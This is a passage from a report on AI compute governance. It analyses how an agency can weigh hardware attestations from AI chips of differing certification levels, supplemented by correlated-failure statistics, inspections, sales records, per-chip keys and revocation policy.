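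assumed use = (91,400 × 10%) + (8,600 × 100%) = 17,740 chips' worth

The reports alone would give 10,000. So lower trust should raise the agency's estimate of how much computing the owner is doing.

### What the weighted count hides

Suppose the rules require reliable reports from at least 90,000 chips. Whether a weighted count of 91,400 meets that requirement depends on how the chips fail.

Take B's 30,000 chips and treat the weight of 0.9 as the chance that a chip is sound, meaning that its attestations are reliable. If every chip had this chance independently of the others, the number of sound chips would average 27,000, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of

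√(30,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 52 chips

The agency could then be almost certain that the true number was within a few hundred of 27,000.

Now suppose that all of B's attestations depend on one vendor key, and that there is a 10% chance someone has stolen it. Either all 30,000 chips are sound or none are. The average is still 27,000, but the standard deviation is

30,000 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 9,000 chips

One vendor's chips are much more likely to fail together than independently, because they share a design, firmware and a certificate authority. Even a weak link between them matters. For n chips, each with a chance p of being sound and a correlation ρ between any two of them,

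standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of just 0.01 raises B's standard deviation from 52 to about 900.

If each vendor's chips are all sound or all unsound, and the three vendors fail independently, these are the possible results for the whole data center:

| Vendors whose chips are sound | Sound chips | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100,000 | 44.55% |
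| A and B | 90,000 | 44.55% |
| A and C | 70,000 | 4.95% |
| A only | 60,000 | 4.95% |
| Any result without A | 40,000 or fewer | 1% |

Only one of these results, 90,000, is close to 91,400, and it only just meets the requirement. There is also an 11% chance that the agency can rely on no more than 70,000 chips, which would be practically impossible if failures were independent.

The vendors' evidence may not fail independently either. If A's and B's GPUs are in servers with the same model of CPU, an attack like TEE.fail could undermine the evidence from all 90,000. A flaw in a shared design such as Caliptra could also affect several vendors at once.

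An agency should therefore publish the number of chips at each level and the largest number that a single failure could discredit. It can calculate the second number without guessing a probability. In this case, that number is 60,000 if the vendors share nothing important and 90,000 if A and B share a vulnerable CPU.

A weighted count also treats the owner's choices as random. An owner who wants to hide a training run will probably put it on C's chips, where cheating is easiest, and the average quality of the other 90,000 chips won't help the agency find it.

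### Why levels do not supply probabilities

A level is a rank, so it doesn't show whether 3C chips fail half as often as 2B chips or a hundredth as often. No evidence supports the weights above, and the result is sensitive to them. If the agency had chosen 0.8 for B instead of 0.9, the weighted count would have been 88,400, below the required 90,000.

The most direct evidence would be a record of how many chip models at each level had been broken, and how soon. There are too few AI chip models for this to work well. If none of 20 independent models at a level had failed, the agency could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 14%. To support a weight of 0.99 at the same confidence, it would need about 300 independent models without a failure. A handful of vendors won't produce that many for decades, and successive models from one vendor often aren't independent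 because they share parts, as the chips with the EUCLEAK flaw did.

A clean record could also mean that nobody had looked for flaws. Researchers tend to study popular chips, and an owner who finds a way to falsify reports has a strong reason to keep it secret. A scheme could improve the record by paying outside teams to attack each certified model for a fixed time and publishing how far they got.

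Random inspections provide evidence about how the owner is behaving, but not about whether the chips could resist an attack next month. If inspectors compared the reports of 300 randomly chosen chips with reliable measurements and found no mismatch, the agency could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of chips were misreporting during the inspection.

The weight a verifier should give a chip's evidence also depends on who owns the chip, since even a weak chip sends true reports if nobody attacks it. Published levels should describe only the chip, and each agency should add its own judgment about the owner.

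For now, the best rule for formal decisions is probably a minimum certification level that rises with the stakes. Weighting evidence by level is more useful for deciding which data centers to inspect first, because a bad guess there wastes some of the inspectors' time but doesn't determine whether anyone is found in violation.

### Evidence from outside the chip

Other evidence can make up for a low level if the owner would need a different trick to fake it. Suppose C's attestations would expose half of all false reports, and an inspection would expose 80% of them. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss a false report is

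0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Together, they would catch 90%. These figures are as speculative as the weights, but they show why adding a second, moderately good check can help more than slightly improving the chip.

An inspector should look at the chip's serial number and seals, and sometimes take a chip away for testing. Asking the chip to sign a challenge does not provide a second check on its own, because an owner who has extracted the key can produce the signature from another machine.

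Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and they choose n at random,

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the owner has moved 500 of C's 10,000 chips elsewhere, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of revealing it. If the owner has moved only 100, the chance falls to about 45%. Both figures assume a surprise inspection.

Sales records can reveal chips that send no attestations, which no certification level can do. If vendor C's records show that it delivered 12,000 chips to an owner who declares 10,000, the agency knows to ask about the other 2,000. The records are less useful once chips have passed through several resellers, and the agency has to trust the vendor to keep honest records.

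Network measurements can help check usage reports. Chips that work together on a large training run typically exchange a lot of data in a regular pattern. If C's chips report thousands of small, separate jobs while the network between them carries traffic typical of one large run, something is wrong. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its volume or timing. The owner usually controls the network equipment, so the agency would need its own sealed meters. Even then, the owner could add meaningless traffic to hide the pattern.

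Each kind of evidence supports only some conclusions. Finding a chip in the right rack confirms its location but doesn't show that its usage reports are accurate, so C's grade for reporting of use should stay at 1A. The agency can record the inspection next to the grade and explain how the two together met its requirement.

### A separate key in every chip

Per-device attestation keys, which NVIDIA's GPUs already have, limit the damage from some attacks but not all:

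| What goes wrong | One key shared by B's 30,000 chips | A separate key in each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts the key from one chip | All 30,000 are in doubt | One chip is in doubt |
| A design flaw makes every key easy to extract | All 30,000 | All 30,000, but the owner must attack each one |
| Someone steals the vendor's certificate-signing key | All 30,000 | All 30,000, unless the verifier can recognize the original keys |
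| Someone steals the vendor's copies of the chips' keys | All 30,000 | Every chip whose key the vendor kept |

The third case is less serious if the verifier has a list of the chips' public keys from before the theft. The thief can create convincing certificates for new keys, but those keys won't be on the list. The verifier could keep trusting B's existing chips and reject any new keys until the vendor replaces its signing key.

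Such a list doesn't help in the fourth case, because the thief has the real private keys. Lundblade and colleagues note that a manufacturer may create keys outside the device and then transfer them, sometimes by courier, which gives thieves more chances to steal them. Evaluators grading key protection should therefore examine the factory as well as the chip. A chip that generates its own key and never releases it avoids this risk.

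Separate keys for each chip reduce privacy, as they do for security keys. AI chips usually belong to companies, so the main concern is commercial. A verifier that collects attestations over time could learn how many chips a company has, when it bought them and how it moves them between sites. Two customers of a cloud provider could also discover that they had used the same chip. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) discusses "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a malicious verifier or relying party extracts information, such as stable identifiers, that the device would not otherwise disclose.

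One remedy is to give each verifier a different identifier for the same chip:

identifier for one verifier = hash(chip's identifier ‖ verifier's identifier)

The agency could still count distinct chips and notice when one disappeared, but it couldn't match its records with a cloud customer's. This works only if the chip also uses a different signing key for each verifier, since a shared public key would let them link their records of the same chip.

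A stronger remedy is Direct Anonymous Attestation, the approach behind the ECDAA method in FIDO's metadata. The *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* list includes a March 2026 draft that fits this approach into the IETF's attestation architecture. Complete anonymity would suit a cloud customer who only needs to know that a chip is genuine, but not an agency that has to count chips, because one chip could supply the attestations for several.

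### When installed chips lose their level

A website that stops trusting a security key can ask the customer to use another one. A hospital renting GPUs can similarly move its work to a different chip model. But an agency cannot easily replace the chips in someone else's data center. If it rejected all attestations from B's model, it would lose evidence from 30,000 chips, most of which might still be producing accurate reports. Replacing them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost the owner $900 million and could take years.

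If chips no longer had to report after losing their certification, a dishonest owner who wanted to avoid reporting could break one chip and publish the method to trigger revocation. Chips that lose a level should therefore keep sending reports while undergoing extra checks.

The FIDO Alliance rule for revoked models covers only new registrations, and the same split would work for chips. An agency could stop accepting new installations of B's model immediately and choose among these responses for the existing ones:

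| Response | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | New firmware can repair the flaw | The owner has until the deadline to exploit it |
| Reduced weight | The flaw requires slow, expensive work on every chip | Nobody knows the right weight |
| Physical checks | The attestations may be worthless | Inspectors are scarce, and chips can misreport between visits |

Suppose the flaw lets the owner's software change the usage counters, and new firmware fixes it. The agency could allow 30 days for the update and then reject attestations from older versions. It should not rely on the usage reports in the meantime. If the flaw might also have exposed the attestation keys, the chips need new keys too.

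A reduced weight makes more sense if the owner would have to open every chip. The agency might lower B's weight from 0.9 to 0.7 and inspect the data center sooner than planned. Voit and colleagues provide a suitable warning category for genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities, separate from the one for hardware that the verifier considers untrustworthy.

Neither response works if the theft of a vendor key has made all of B's attestations worthless. A grace period would give the thief more time. Halving B's weight to 0.45 would reduce the weighted count to 77,900, but that total would still include 13,500 for B's chips. The agency would have to rely on inspections, sales records and network measurements until the vendor could install new keys, if the chips allow that.

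Inspectors could not visit every affected data center at once, so the agency should decide beforehand which ones to visit first. It should also keep an up-to-date record of where B's chips are, so that if the key is stolen, inspectors have a starting point that doesn't depend on it.
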